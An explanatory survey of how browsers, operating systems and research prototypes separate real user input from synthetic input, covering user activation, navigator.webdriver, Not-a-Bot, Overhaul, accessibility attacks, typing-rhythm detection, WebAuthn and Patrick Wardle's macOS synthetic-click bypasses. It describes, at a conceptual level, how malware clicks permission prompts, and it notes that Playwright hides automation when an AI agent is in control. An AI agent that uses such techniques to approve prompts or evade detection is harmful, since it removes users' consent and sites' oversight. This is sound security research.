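The rules for user activation are still changing. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) announced that sticky activation would carry over when the user moves to another page of the same site, partly so that the new page can bring up an on-screen keyboard. Jesup (2026) proposed adding game controllers to the written rules. Chromium already counts a controller button press as activation, although pages read controllers by repeatedly checking their state and no input event occurs. Activation can therefore exist without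 an event whose isTrusted value a script could check.

### Misusing a real gesture

The browser records that the user pressed something in the page, but not what they thought they were agreeing to. A page can draw a fake "Play" button and open an advertisement when the user clicks it. The click is trusted and counts as user activation, so the pop-up blocker allows the advertisement to open. A click anywhere else on the page would also work, because activation applies to the whole window rather than to the button.

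text/plain describes a more serious version that it calls gesture jacking or gesture laundering. A page asks the visitor to hold down the Enter key. The first press allows the page to open a pop-up containing another site, such as a payment page, and the continuing key presses then activate the "Confirm" button there. Ruderman's 2004 attack used the letters of the word "only" in much the same way against the browser's own dialogs.

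Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *All Your Clicks Belong to Me*, searched the 250,000 most popular sites for scripts that intercept genuine clicks, either to send commands to another application in the user's name or to produce realistic traffic for advertisements. They found 437 third-party scripts doing this on 613 sites. According to Help Net Security's *What can be done about the rising click interception threat?*, some of the scripts intercepted clicks only on a user's first visit, which made them harder to notice. The researchers considered having the browser show which script was behind a link, but that would leave the user with another security decision. They also considered having browsers enforce rules about which scripts may alter links.

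Only about one in 400 sites had intercepting scripts, but misleading links are much more common. Sanchez-Rola, Balzarotti and Kruegel built a program that made nearly 2.5 million clicks and compared what each page showed with what happened after the click. The vast majority of domains either obscured the real target of links or gave too little information for the user to make an informed choice. Their test was broader than Zhang and colleagues', since a link can be unclear even if no one has hijacked it.

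A developer on the forum of WICG, a W3C community group that discusses ideas for new web features, argued that the time limit does little good. A page designed to annoy visitors will do so on the first gesture, he said, so blocking features after that mostly hinders legitimate pages. He was probably right about a single pop-up, which a page can open as soon as the visitor clicks. But consumption still limits how many pop-ups a page can open, and a page that never gets a click can't open any.

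### Why automated input is trusted

Developers test websites with programs that operate a browser and whose clicks must work like a user's. The W3C's standard for this, WebDriver, lets a separate program control a browser and is meant primarily for running tests. Chrome also has the DevTools Protocol, a set of commands that debugging tools send to the browser. One of them, Input.dispatchKeyEvent, sends a key press to the page, including the text it should produce and any modifier keys.

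Events sent through these routes have isTrusted set to true. The definition requires only that the browser create the event and deliver it to the page, and the browser does both when the controlling program requests a click. The documentation for Puppeteer, a tool for automating browsers, states that all the input events it generates are trusted. It notes that sites can detect untrusted clicks by reading isTrusted or by checking for missing mouse-down and mouse-up events, which precede every trusted click.

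If automated clicks were untrusted, they wouldn't produce user activation, and developers couldn't use them to test a button that opens a pop-up or makes the page full-screen. Browser makers also need automated clicks to produce activation. *Test for click activation trigger*, a shared browser test hosted on Searchfox, makes an automated click on a page and then checks that the page has an activation to consume. WHATWG also defines an optional WebDriver command that consumes a page's activation, so that testers can see what happens when it runs out.

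In September 2023, WebKit's developers changed it so that only the events listed in the standard produced user activation, but they withdrew the change because it caused a bug elsewhere. The version they adopted a year later gives activation to some automation scripts but not all.

WebDriver is the browser's counterpart to XTEST, but it is harder for an attacker to reach. A web page can't send WebDriver commands to the browser displaying it. Someone has to start the browser with remote control enabled, or give a program permission to control it some other way.

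### What navigator.webdriver reports

A site can also read the navigator.webdriver property to check whether the whole browser is under automated control. According to an early W3C draft (2015), this property would let sites detect control by WebDriver and could help against denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overwhelms a site with requests.

Shekyan (2017) proposed the property for Chrome in *Intent to Implement & Ship*. A Google engineer compared it to an "evil bit", after an old joke about requiring malicious network traffic to label itself. Attackers could remove the property from their copy of the browser. Another developer noted that they might not need to modify the browser, because a script could delete the property before the site read it.

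Shekyan agreed that the property was "not a protection from anything", but thought it would save work, because sites already checked many signals to detect automation and could stop early if the browser reported that it was automated. Philip Jägenstedt doubted that enough browsers would do this for the saving to matter. Shekyan's first attempt stalled while he sought changes to the specification, but the major browsers supported the property by May 2018.

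Mozilla's *Add navigator.webdriver attribute* likewise stresses that the property isn't a foolproof way to detect automation. It describes the property as a way to let a page behave differently during a test. That works well when the same people run the site and the test, because they have no reason to hide the automation.

MDN's *Navigator* lists the settings that make the property true. In Chrome, they are the flag for automation, the flag for running without a visible window, and a debugging port set to 0, which lets Chrome choose the port number. According to that list, the property is false if someone starts Chrome with a fixed port number and neither flag, even while a program sends trusted clicks through the port.

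Firefox can make the opposite error and identify a person using the browser by hand as automated. Its `navigator.webdriver` property is currently true whenever the remote-control component is running, even if no automation tool is connected. An open Mozilla bug report, *navigator.webdriver active flag has to be bound to the WebDriver session lifetime*, asks for the property to be true only while a tool is connected.

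Automation tools can also change the value. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports in *How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect* that since June 2025 Microsoft's automation tool Playwright has set it to false when an AI agent is in control.

### The proposal to mark extensions' events

In February 2019, Shekyan (2019) brought a related proposal to WICG, titled *Synthetic user events dispatched from isolated worlds*. Extensions can click buttons and submit forms in a page, but this does not change navigator.webdriver. He proposed setting it to true when an extension dispatched an interface event. He argued that the specification's phrase "under remote control" could be read generously to cover any input that came from outside the page and that the browser had not initiated.

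Clicks that extensions make with click() or dispatchEvent already have isTrusted set to false. A site can therefore tell that a script made the click, but not whether the script was its own or an extension's. Shekyan's proposal would have let sites distinguish the two.

He had written a trial patch for Chrome. Whenever a script created an interface event, the patch checked whether the script was running in an isolated world. If it was, the patch set a flag for the entire process displaying the page. So if a password manager created one such event while filling in a form, everything the user did afterwards in that process would also appear to come from an automated browser.

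An extension could also easily avoid the patch by inserting its script into the page itself, where the script would no longer run in an isolated world or set the flag. Shekyan acknowledged this and thought this kind of control deserved the same treatment, but his patch didn't provide it.

The only other participant in the discussion, marcosc, objected that the idea was specific to extensions and suggested taking it directly to Mozilla or Chrome. Shekyan replied that extensions were just an example and that he hoped the flag would cover events from any source "other than human interface devices".

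The broader version would have been much harder to build. A browser on X can't tell an XTEST click from a mouse click, and the Chrome developers discussing isTrusted in 2015 had found that Android offered no way to distinguish programmatic input from the user's. Where a browser could make the distinction, the flag would also have identified people who use voice control.

marcosc said he was not an expert and suggested raising the matter with the people who maintain the WebDriver specification. The archived discussion ends there, and MDN's list of settings that make navigator.webdriver true doesn't mention extensions.

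## Tying input to a person: research and hardware since 2005

The flags that X, Windows and browsers attach to events describe the route an event took through software. From about 2005, security researchers tried to use the same events as evidence that a person was at the computer and had asked for what a program was about to do.

### Not-a-Bot signs for recent activity

*Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way for a computer to prove to a distant server that someone had just used its keyboard or mouse. The aim was to limit the damage from botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam, flood websites with requests and click on advertisements for money.

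An infected computer's operating system can't be trusted to report on its own user. The researchers therefore put a small program, the attester, underneath the operating system, where it reads the keyboard and mouse directly. A security chip in the computer releases the attester's signing key only if nobody has altered the attester's code. Malware that controls the operating system can request a signature but can't produce one itself.

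When the user sends an email, the mail program gives the attester a hash of the message, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The attester tracks the time since the last key press and the last mouse click, and the mail program sets the maximum delay allowed. If the activity is recent enough, the attester signs a statement containing the hash, the two delays and a single-use number. The mail server checks the signature, compares the hash with the message and rejects any statement that reuses a number. For web requests, the limit is one second, and the statement leaves out the exact delays so that websites can't use them to track people.

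The hash ties each signature to one message, whereas CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, are not tied to a message. Spammers were already getting visitors to other sites to solve CAPTCHAs in exchange for free content.

But the attester can only infer what the user meant. Gummadi and colleagues considered having it prompt the user about each message, but decided that people would soon click "OK" out of habit. They also tried matching the text of a message against recent keystrokes, which became too complicated because people switch windows, delete text and paste. They therefore relied on timing, which lets a bot wait until the user presses any key and then request a signature for its own spam. The researchers called this "harvesting". To limit it, the attester leaves at least a second between signatures and doesn't let a bot save up keystrokes for later.

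The researchers estimated the effect from a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel. They combined these with recorded malware traffic and spam collections, and simulated a bot that held back its requests until the user was active. Even against this bot, the spam that got past a well-tuned filter fell by more than 92%. Servers could give low priority to more than 89% of the requests in a flood and refuse more than 87% of automated clicks on advertisements. The servers lost no legitimate mail or clicks.

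The spam result depends on a mail provider requiring signatures from its customers. The provider can then make its filter much stricter, because a signature lets through any genuine message that the filter would have discarded.

All three figures measure volume. A limit of one message per second severely hinders a spammer who needs to send thousands an hour, but a program that has to press "Allow" only once needs a single keystroke from the user, which will probably come soon.

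### A camera button that belongs to the system

Not-a-Bot's attester can detect that somebody pressed a key, but not what the key press was for. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues addressed this in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). In their design, a video-calling program reserves a space in its window, and the operating system puts a camera button there that the program can't alter. Pressing this button, which they called an access control gadget, both starts the camera and grants permission to use it, so the user never sees an "Allow" dialog.

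To make sure that the user can see the gadget, the system activates it only after it has been completely visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. This rule is meant to defeat pages and programs that make a button appear under a moving finger. To make sure that the press is genuine, the system delivers only input from physical devices and doesn't let any program generate input for another.

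For a single photograph, the part of the system that manages the camera takes the picture at the moment of the press and hands it to the program. The program can't keep the permission and take a picture later, when the camera may be pointing at something else.

Roesner and colleagues reviewed 631 published security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that involved access to resources such as the user's files, clipboard or location. By their analysis, the design would have prevented 61 of the 70. They also examined 100 popular Android apps. At the time, installing an app gave it permanent access to everything it requested. Only five of the apps needed permanent access, for example because they had to react to incoming text messages. For the other 95, access tied to a button press or a schedule would have been enough.

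Developers would have had to adapt their programs, although the changes were small. Adding the gadgets to Microsoft Word took about 145 lines of code.

A hostile program can still trick a person into giving it access. Roesner and colleagues described two games that do this. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the circles are gadgets that give the game the player's location. Another game tells the player to press Ctrl-V to win, which pastes the clipboard's contents into the game. The input comes from a real device and reaches a real gadget, but the player thinks it is a move in a game. The researchers accepted this risk partly because such a trick is clear evidence of bad intent, and the program's maker could face legal action for it.

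### Overhaul repairs the XTEST gap

*Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) aims to give existing Linux programs similar protection without rewriting them. This first required changing the X server, because XTEST clicks carried no mark to distinguish them from hardware clicks. The modified server tags each event with the driver or extension that produced it.

When a device event reaches a program's window, the server tells the kernel which program received it and when. If the program then tries to open the camera or microphone, the kernel allows it only if the program received its last device event less than two seconds earlier. A limit of under one second sometimes blocked legitimate programs. The same rule covers screenshots and the clipboard.

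Many programs consist of several processes. A browser may receive the user's click in one process and open the camera in another. Onarlioglu and colleagues say that BINDER, an earlier system that matched network connections with user input, did not handle this. Overhaul passes along the time of the last input whenever one process starts another or sends it a message.

Overhaul shows an alert at the top of the screen instead of asking the user for permission. The alert includes a picture the user chose in advance, so that other programs can't forge it. To test the alerts, the researchers had 46 computer science students search the web while a hidden program tried to use the camera. Overhaul blocked the attempt and displayed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped to report it at once, 16 mentioned it when asked afterwards, and 6 had noticed nothing. All 46 had earlier made a Skype call under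 Overhaul and found it no different from usual.

One of the researchers also ran spying software for 21 days on two of their own computers, only one of which had Overhaul. The software collected passwords and pictures of a bank account from the unprotected computer and nothing from the other.

The researchers wrote the spying software themselves, and it received no clicks because it ran in the background. A game that the user is playing would get a new two-second window of access with every click. Overhaul would show an alert if the game opened the microphone, but would not stop it. The researchers acknowledged that their guarantees were weaker than those of Roesner and colleagues. Overhaul also breaks screenshots taken after a delay, because the user's click has expired by then.

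If someone operated Skype with a voice-control program that uses XTEST, Overhaul would ignore the program's clicks, so Skype could not open the camera.

### Twelve attacks through accessibility tools

Jang, Song and colleagues had already studied this conflict from the attacker's side in *A11y Attacks* (2014; "A11y" is short for "accessibility"). They looked for three checks on each of four systems: whether an accessibility tool verifies that its commands come from the user, whether the operating system limits what the tool can control, and whether an application can recognise input from such a tool.

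| System | Check in the built-in voice tool | Check in the operating system | Check in applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 8.1 | none | integrity levels | none |
| Ubuntu 13.10 | no such tool | none | none |
| iOS 6 | none | none | none |
| Android 4.4 on a Moto X | voice matching | the user's approval at setup | none |

They reported twelve attacks, eleven of them new. Ten relied on missing or weak checks on input, and the other two stole passwords through the interfaces that let tools read the screen.

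In one attack on Windows, malware running at the ordinary medium level started Windows Speech Recognition, which always ran with administrator rights, and opened a system settings tool that also had them. Windows would have blocked the malware's clicks on that tool, so the malware played a synthetic voice reading menu commands through the computer's loudspeaker. Speech Recognition carried them out and opened a command window with administrator rights. On the Moto X, malware could record the user saying the phone's wake phrase and play it back later.

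Jang and colleagues wrote that no system gave applications a precise way to tell hardware input from accessibility input. Windows had GetCurrentInputMessageSource by then, but it also classified input from approved accessibility programs as hardware input, so it could not distinguish the two precisely.

They argued that the weaknesses came from the purpose of accessibility support. A voice-control program for someone who can't use their hands has to operate every application and the system itself. The operating system can't restrict such a program without making it useless, so the program itself has to check whether the voice belongs to the user, which is difficult and expensive. Applications also work with accessibility tools automatically, because standard buttons respond to a tool the same way they respond to a finger. On Android, both trigger the function performClick, and a developer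 who wanted to treat them differently had to build a custom button.

Removing injection would stop the attacks that depend on synthetic clicks, but it would shut out the disabled people who rely on it. US law is another reason to keep it, since a 1998 amendment requires the federal government's technology to be accessible.

Jang and colleagues proposed permission prompts that disabled people could answer directly. The system could read the question aloud to a blind user, who would answer by pressing F or J, keys that can be found by touch. Someone who can't use a keyboard could say "yes" or "no" to the system itself. Checking a voice for two words should be easier than checking it for every possible command. The system could then refuse synthetic clicks at its prompts without shutting these users out, though the researchers admitted that the design would not suit every disability.

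They also recommended separate permissions for reading other programs and for controlling them, and a way for developers to block accessibility tools from individual buttons. Such a block would also stop people who depend on these tools from pressing the button.

Apple removed the weaknesses that allowed synthetic touches and background screenshots in iOS 7. Google was less receptive to the seven bug reports that Kalysch, Bove and Müller describe in *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (2018). It marked three "won't fix" and gave the rest a low severity or no security rating.

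### USB devices that type

Not-a-Bot, access control gadgets and Overhaul all trust input devices. Gummadi and colleagues assumed that users would not build custom input hardware to attack their own machines, and Onarlioglu and colleagues assumed that the hardware contained no malicious functions.

A USB device reports its type to the computer, and the computer normally accepts the report. The USB Rubber Ducky, a tool sold for security testing, registers as a keyboard and types commands stored on it. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) reports that a criminal group known as FIN7 mailed similar devices to employees of transport, insurance and defence organisations. When an employee plugged one in, it typed commands that installed malware.

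These keystrokes are hardware input, so Windows would report them as "hardware", Not-a-Bot would sign attestations based on them, and Overhaul would treat them as the user's. But the device needs somewhere useful to type, so a locked screen that accepts only a password will usually stop it.

Some defences look for typing that is too fast or too regular, but an attacker can slow the typing down and vary the delays. Lotto and colleagues tested whether software could still recognise such typing by its rhythm. They measured how long each key stays down and how long passes before the next key press. Their detectors received only these times, not the keys, so they would not need to store what people type.

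The data came from 18,816 recorded typing sessions. For each one, the researchers produced artificial versions with the same keys in the same order but different timing. They generated the timing in twelve ways, from simple random numbers to neural networks trained on human typing. They then trained five types of detector, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

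They measured the detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine session as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. After 70 keystrokes, the random forest scored above 0.9 on every method when trained on that method, but its scores often fell sharply on methods it was not trained on.

The random forest did better when trained on a mixture of four methods, scoring above 0.9 on nine of the twelve and 0.887 on a tenth. It scored only 0.712 and 0.714 on the other two, so it would put nearly three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Both were simple methods. One copied random pairs of times from real typing, and the other chose each time based on the previous one. The neural networks' imitations were easier to catch, so an attacker might do better with a simple method.

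Lotto and colleagues did not send any of this typing through a real USB device, which would have changed the timing somewhat. They also did not measure how often a detector would raise false alarms in everyday use, and their recordings did not cover every accessibility tool. A password manager that types for its user would presumably look like a machine. The delay also matters, because a short command can do damage in fewer than 70 keystrokes.

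### A touch on a security key

A presence check can avoid the shared input path. A security key is a small device that stores secret keys for signing in to websites and has a sensor for the user to touch. Software on the computer can send the device a request but can't trigger the sensor.

Websites use security keys through WebAuthn, a web standard for signing in with cryptographic keys that each work for only one site. W3C's *Proposed Advancement of Web Authentication* (2026) describes these cryptographic keys as bound to "authenticators", which can be separate devices or part of a phone or computer. The first version of WebAuthn became a standard in 2019, and the W3C published the third on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

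To sign a user in, the website sends a random number, called a challenge. The browser combines it with the site's address and passes a hash of the result to the security key, which usually blinks. When the user touches it, the device signs the hash together with a short record of its own. That record contains two flags:

- **User presence** means that someone interacted with the authenticator, for example by touching it.
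- **User verification** means that the authenticator also checked who it was, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint.

The signature covers both flags, so malware on the computer can't switch them on afterwards without invalidating it. The presence flag alone doesn't identify anyone. Corbado, a company that sells sign-in software, points out that the person could be anybody at the device. Verification narrows this to someone who knows the PIN or whose fingerprint the device has stored.

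Some authenticators have no touch sensor. On desktops and laptops, according to Corbado, the operating system enforces user presence for passkeys (sign-in keys that the computer itself can store) by showing a dialog. If the user can answer that dialog with an ordinary click, the user-presence flag is only as reliable as the dialog's protection against synthetic clicks, and malware developers repeatedly found ways to click permission dialogs on macOS in the 2010s. CADE's *W3C advances Web Authentication Level 3 for stronger browser-based sign-ins* (2026) notes that authenticators can prove their properties cryptographically, so a bank's website could accept only models with a touch sensor.

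Apple has built a similar check into its own devices. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects secret keys. Every iPhone since the iPhone X and every Mac with Apple's own chips has this link, and Apple Pay uses it. Apple designed it so that even software in the kernel can't fake a button press.

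Neither kind of press shows that the person knew what they were approving. Most security keys have no screen to display the request. If malware controls the computer, it can wait until the user starts signing in to their email, then send the key a request from the user's bank instead. The key blinks as usual, the user touches it, and the malware receives a valid signature for the bank. The signed data includes the site's address, which protects people from fake websites because an honest browser fills in the true address. However, malware that bypasses the browser can supply any address.

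The touch also approves only the request that was waiting for it. After sign-in, most websites recognise the browser by a cookie, a small piece of data it stores, and don't require another touch each time the user clicks a button. A program that can inject clicks can then use the account without anyone touching the security key.

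## macOS and programs that clicked permission prompts, 2011 to 2019

By 2011, Mac malware was clicking "Allow" on the permission prompts it triggered. Apple first blocked synthetic clicks on one kind of prompt, then on several, and in 2018 it restricted which programs could send them at all. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, found a way past each of these defences.

### What the malware got for its clicks

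Much of this malware targeted the keychain, the encrypted store where macOS keeps a user's passwords, private keys and certificates. When a program requests an item it isn't authorized to read, macOS prompts the user to allow or deny the request.

DevilRobber spread in 2011 inside altered copies of ordinary Mac applications shared on The Pirate Bay. Brod (2011), in *Backdoor:OSX/DevilRobber.A*, described several variants for the security company F-Secure. All of them stole the user's Bitcoin wallet, some used the computer to mine Bitcoin, and one took the keychain. Wardle (2018), in *The Mouse is Mightier than the Sword*, showed how the malware got past the keychain's permission prompt. One script requested the keychain's contents while another looked for the prompt and pressed "Allow". The malware ran the second script 300 times, probably because each approval released only one item.

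Genieo was adware, software that makes money by showing advertisements. According to Malwarebytes' *Genieo installer tricks keychain* (2015), its installer posed as a download manager and asked for an administrator's password, as many installers do. A second program then started in the background, requested access to the keychain and clicked "Allow" as soon as the prompt appeared. The access seems to have been for getting Safari's list of extensions, so that the program could add one of its own. According to AppleInsider, the keychain prompt required only a click, not a password, because Apple did not want users to have to type their password several times in quick succession.

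Wardle instead described the prompt as Safari's warning about a new extension. The installer had separate routines for clicking "Install", "Trust" and the keychain's "Allow" button, so it could probably click through both prompts.

FruitFly let a person operate a Mac remotely. Researchers discovered it in 2017, but according to the US Justice Department, an indictment alleges that a programmer in Ohio wrote the malware and had been using it to break into thousands of computers since 2003. The victims included companies, schools and a police department.

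In *Offensive malware analysis*, Wardle (2017) worked out what FruitFly could do by building his own control server, sending commands to an infected virtual machine, and recording the mouse and keyboard events that followed. One command took a screen position and a number from 0 to 7 that specified whether to move the pointer, click, double-click, or press or release either button. Other commands typed keys and took screenshots. An operator could therefore see a prompt and click the correct button, which Wardle demonstrated on a keychain prompt. This gave the operator access to whatever the prompt protected, while DevilRobber's clicks served only one purpose.

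### Apple closes the keychain window

In Malwarebytes' *A look at the OS X “BrokenChain” vulnerability* (2015), published in September a few days after the report on Genieo, Thomas Reed compared two ways for a program to click the keychain prompt. DevilRobber had used AppleScript, Apple's language for automating other programs. By 2015, clicking the prompt this way required the accessibility permission, which the user could grant only by going through several steps and entering an administrator's password. Reed thought few users would do this for a program they didn't know.

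But small utilities could click the same button without permission by sending a plain mouse click through Core Graphics, one of Apple's system libraries.

Two developers at the company Myki had just demonstrated an attack of this kind. They guessed the button's position from the screen size, and the guess was wrong on Reed's iMac. Reed found that a malicious program didn't need to guess, because any program could get the exact positions of open windows from the system. He also noted that the attack could not reach items in iCloud Keychain, and that a locked keychain would still require its password, although by default the keychain stays unlocked while the user is logged in.

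Reed suggested two fixes. Apple could require the keychain password for every such request, or it could isolate this window and similar ones from other programs, which would be harder but more general. Apple fixed the problem in October by "disabling synthetic clicks for keychain access windows", according to its *About the security content of OS X El Capitan 10.11.1*. This was a narrow form of Reed's second suggestion, limited to one kind of window.

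### High Sierra's three checks

By the release of macOS High Sierra in 2017, a synthetic click on a protected prompt had to pass several checks.

The accessibility permission was the oldest of them. macOS records each grant in the database of a system called Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC. For some years, a program with administrator rights could grant itself the permission by adding its own name to this database. The malware ColdRoot contained a command to do this. The blogger Phil Stokes revealed in 2016 that the installer for Dropbox, the file-sharing service, contained one too. Apple then placed the database under System Integrity Protection, which prevents even programs with administrator rights from changing certain system files. The prompt for the accessibility permission also had to reject synthetic clicks, or a program could have approved its own request.

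According to Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), Wardle's fullest account of the subject, the window server also checked clicks that programs sent through Core Graphics to protected windows. If the sender didn't have the right to create input events, the server blocked the click and wrote in the system log that the sender was "prohibited from synthesizing events".

Some dialogs also checked an origin mark on each click. Every running program on a Mac has a process number, and mouse events carry the number of the program that sent them. X and Windows give programs less information about a click's source. The number 0 stands for the system itself, and clicks from a real mouse carry it. The dialog for approving kernel extensions, code that runs inside the core of the system, ignored a click unless its number was 0 or the dialog's own.

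All this applied only to the windows Apple had chosen to protect. Objective-See reported that on a fully updated High Sierra system, the prompts for the user's location, contacts and calendar accepted ordinary synthetic clicks. Wardle wrote a program that requested the Mac's location and then clicked the prompt itself. He asked why Apple displayed an alert that malware could dismiss so easily.

Apple's choice also left out warnings from other companies' security software, so those developers had to write their own checks. BlockBlock, a tool by Wardle that warns when a program arranges to start automatically, ignored clicks unless they came from the system or from a program that Apple had signed. Little Snitch, a firewall, checked the sender's process number and another field that distinguishes synthetic events from hardware ones. Wardle noted that Little Snitch made exceptions for two screen-sharing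 programs, presumably so that people could answer its warnings from another computer.

### Mouse Keys turns a keystroke into a click

High Sierra's protected dialogs treated a click from process 0 as a click from the user, so Wardle looked for ways to make the system send one.

He found the first in Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature for people who can't use a mouse. When it is on, the keys on the numeric keypad move the pointer, and the 5 key clicks. The system makes these clicks itself, so they carry the number 0 and protected dialogs accept them. Otherwise, people who rely on Mouse Keys couldn't respond to those dialogs.

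The flaw was that Mouse Keys also accepted synthetic keystrokes. A program could send a keystroke, and the system would convert it into a click and deliver it as the system's own. The user didn't need to have turned Mouse Keys on, because its checkbox was in System Preferences, which was not among the protected windows, and a program could tick it with an ordinary synthetic click. Wardle's program used this method to copy the passwords out of the keychain without administrator rights. It could also approve a kernel extension.

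Apple (2017) released a fix for CVE-2017-7150 on 5 October. According to the advisory, which credits Wardle, macOS would now require the user's password before giving a program access to the keychain. Reed had suggested this two years earlier. A password is a better defence here than another check on the click, because a program without the password can't get access even if macOS mistakes its synthetic clicks for real ones.

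The repair did not extend to every prompt, though. The kernel extension dialog still accepted a click if the system had sent it.

### Two presses and no release

Wardle found the next flaw by accident in 2018 while testing Apple's fix. To make a click, he copied and pasted the line of code for the press but forgot to change the copy into a release. His program therefore sent two presses in a row, which no working mouse would do.

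macOS could have discarded the second press as an error. Instead it changed the press into a release, which made a complete click, and it recorded itself as the sender of the event it had changed. Wardle's recording shows a press from process 951, his program, followed by a release from process 0. The kernel extension dialog accepted the result.

Loading a kernel extension already required administrator rights, which let a program do nearly anything to the user's files. But the extension also needed a signature that Apple accepted, and Apple rarely gave developers the certificate for making one. Wardle had shown in 2016 that an attacker could get around this by loading another developer's signed driver that had a known flaw, then using the flaw to run code in the kernel. Apple introduced the approval dialog in High Sierra to stop that attack, so the click became the last obstacle for a program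 that already had administrator rights. Wardle complained that developers of legitimate drivers had to send their customers through a dialog that attackers could click for themselves.

A user watching the screen would have seen the prompt appear and the pointer move to it. Wardle showed that malware could avoid this by waiting until nobody had touched the Mac for a while and then reducing the screen's brightness to zero. The display looked switched off, but the dialogs on it still worked.

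### When a trusted sender passes on a request

Mouse Keys and the repaired click involve the same error. The dialog checked which process had sent the event last, and in both cases that was the system. But the system was acting on another program's request, and its process number had replaced that program's.

| What happened first | Sender recorded on the event that completes the click | Kernel extension dialog |
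|---|---|---|
| The user pressed and released a real mouse button | the system | accepted the click |
| A program sent an ordinary press and release | the program | dropped the click |
| A program sent a keystroke while Mouse Keys was on | the system | accepted the click |
| A program sent two presses | the system | accepted the click |

Security engineers call a component like the system here a "confused deputy", one that uses its own authority to carry out somebody else's request. In 2014, Jang and colleagues described another on Windows, a speech recognition program with administrator rights that carried out spoken commands played by malware.

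Refusing every click from the system would also have blocked real mouse clicks, which carried the same number, and clicks from Mouse Keys, which some disabled users depend on. macOS needed to keep track of the original source when it turned one event into another. It could then have treated a click made from a synthetic keystroke as synthetic and still accepted one made from a real press of the 5 key. Overhaul, the research system for Linux, did something similar when it passed the time of the user's last input from one process to the next.

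For the two presses, macOS had kept some of this information. Wardle's recording shows that a second field still marked both events as synthetic, even though the process number on the release was 0. A dialog that read this field would have refused the click. In *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue*, the slides for a later talk, Wardle suggested the field to other developers as a possible way to detect synthetic clicks made by any technique.

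### Mojave restricts the senders

In June 2018 Apple announced macOS Mojave, which would ask the user before letting a program use the camera or microphone or read messages and browsing history. The new prompts would make synthetic clicks more useful to attackers.

Mojave also began ignoring synthetic clicks and keystrokes everywhere unless the user had approved the program that sent them. This applied whether the program used AppleScript or Core Graphics, even in windows Apple hadn't specifically protected. The location and contacts prompts were now protected without being changed, as were the warnings from BlockBlock and Little Snitch. Unapproved programs could no longer tick the Mouse Keys checkbox either.

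Objective-See called this "clearly the right approach", though it expected the change to break a lot of legitimate software. Wardle had criticised the earlier defences for protecting only certain windows, and under the new rule Apple no longer had to choose which ones to protect. Macro programs, testing tools and accessibility software stopped working until each user found the right setting and approved them. Approval let a program click in every application, not only the one the user had in mind.

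Mojave had a separate consent rule for programs that control one another through AppleScript, and it shows how such rules can cause problems for honest users. In Bitsplitting's *Reauthorizing Automation in Mojave* (2018), published a month after Apple's announcement, a developer described mistakenly refusing a request to control the Finder, the Mac's file manager. From then on, the command to show a file in the Finder brought the Finder to the front but did not show the file, and no error message appeared. The privacy settings listed only the programs he had approved, so he could find no entry to change and no way to add one. He reported this to Apple as a missing feature.

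### The applications that needed no approval

The new rule had exceptions that Apple had not announced. In November 2018 Howard Oakley, who writes a blog about the Mac, noticed that Apple had silently updated a file in the TCC system. The Eclectic Light Company's *What does the TCC Compatibility database do?* (2018) describes the file as a list of rules that Mojave loads when the Mac starts. The rules appeared to give certain versions of some applications access to protected functions if they had the right signatures.

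The list included versions of the media player VLC, the web design program Adobe Dreamweaver and the games platform Steam. These programs could send synthetic clicks without the user's approval. Sophos News (2019) gives backward compatibility as the reason.

Wardle read Oakley's post in April 2019 and, according to WIRED, found a way to exploit the list in less than an hour. The weakness was in how macOS checked an application's identity. A developer's cryptographic signature covers an application's code and the other files that come with it. A full check establishes who signed the application and whether the code or those files have changed since. For the applications on the list, Mojave checked who had signed them but not whether they had been changed.

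An attacker could therefore add malicious code to a genuine copy of VLC and run it, and macOS would still recognise the program as VLC. VLC made this particularly easy because it loads plugins from a folder inside the application. ZDNet's *Apple still has problems with stopping synthetic clicks* quotes Wardle as saying that a new unsigned plugin placed in that folder could send clicks. He compared the check to a guard who reads the name on an identity card without looking at whether the card is real.

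Mac owners who had never installed VLC were also exposed. Wardle told SecurityWeek (*Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks*, 2019) that macOS did not distinguish a copy the user had installed from one that malware had downloaded. The malware had to be running on the Mac already, but it needed no special privileges. It could then click through the prompts for the camera, microphone, location, contacts and messages, and in some cases approve a kernel extension.

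Duo's *macOS Mojave flaw could lead to abuse of trusted apps* describes synthetic clicks in Mojave as "essentially off-limits to all apps" apart from this small group of listed applications. Anyone could download a listed application and alter it, so a single exception let an attacker get around the rule for every prompt.

### Apple's response and the current position

Wardle disclosed the flaw at a conference in Monaco in early June 2019, just before Apple's annual developer event. He had told Apple only about a week earlier, and admitted to WIRED that this was hardly enough time to fix it. He said he was trying to pressure Apple because responsible disclosure, in which researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, "isn't working at all".

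Apple told Wardle it had received his report but did not answer WIRED's request for comment before publication. That week, Apple sent users' Macs a new version of the list, dated 5 June, without explanation. Oakley judged from the changes that it should solve problems with Steam, Wacom drawing tablets and some Adobe products (*Apple has pushed an update to Mojave’s TCC privacy protection data*, The Eclectic Light Company, 2019). That sounds more like compatibility work than an attempt to fix the flaw Wardle reported, but he later told an audience that the bug "has already been mitigated", without saying how.

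A complete signature check would stop an attacker from altering VLC, but it would not show who is directing an approved program's clicks. A remote desktop program passes on clicks from whoever is connected to it, and a macro program runs whatever macro it is given. If malware can send requests to either, the resulting clicks come from an unmodified application that the user has approved.

macOS kept the list of exceptions after Mojave. HackTricks' *macOS TCC*, a page in a wiki for security testers, gives the list's location in later versions and says it contains applications that need an exception from the TCC rules. System Integrity Protection protects the file from changes, but anyone can read it.

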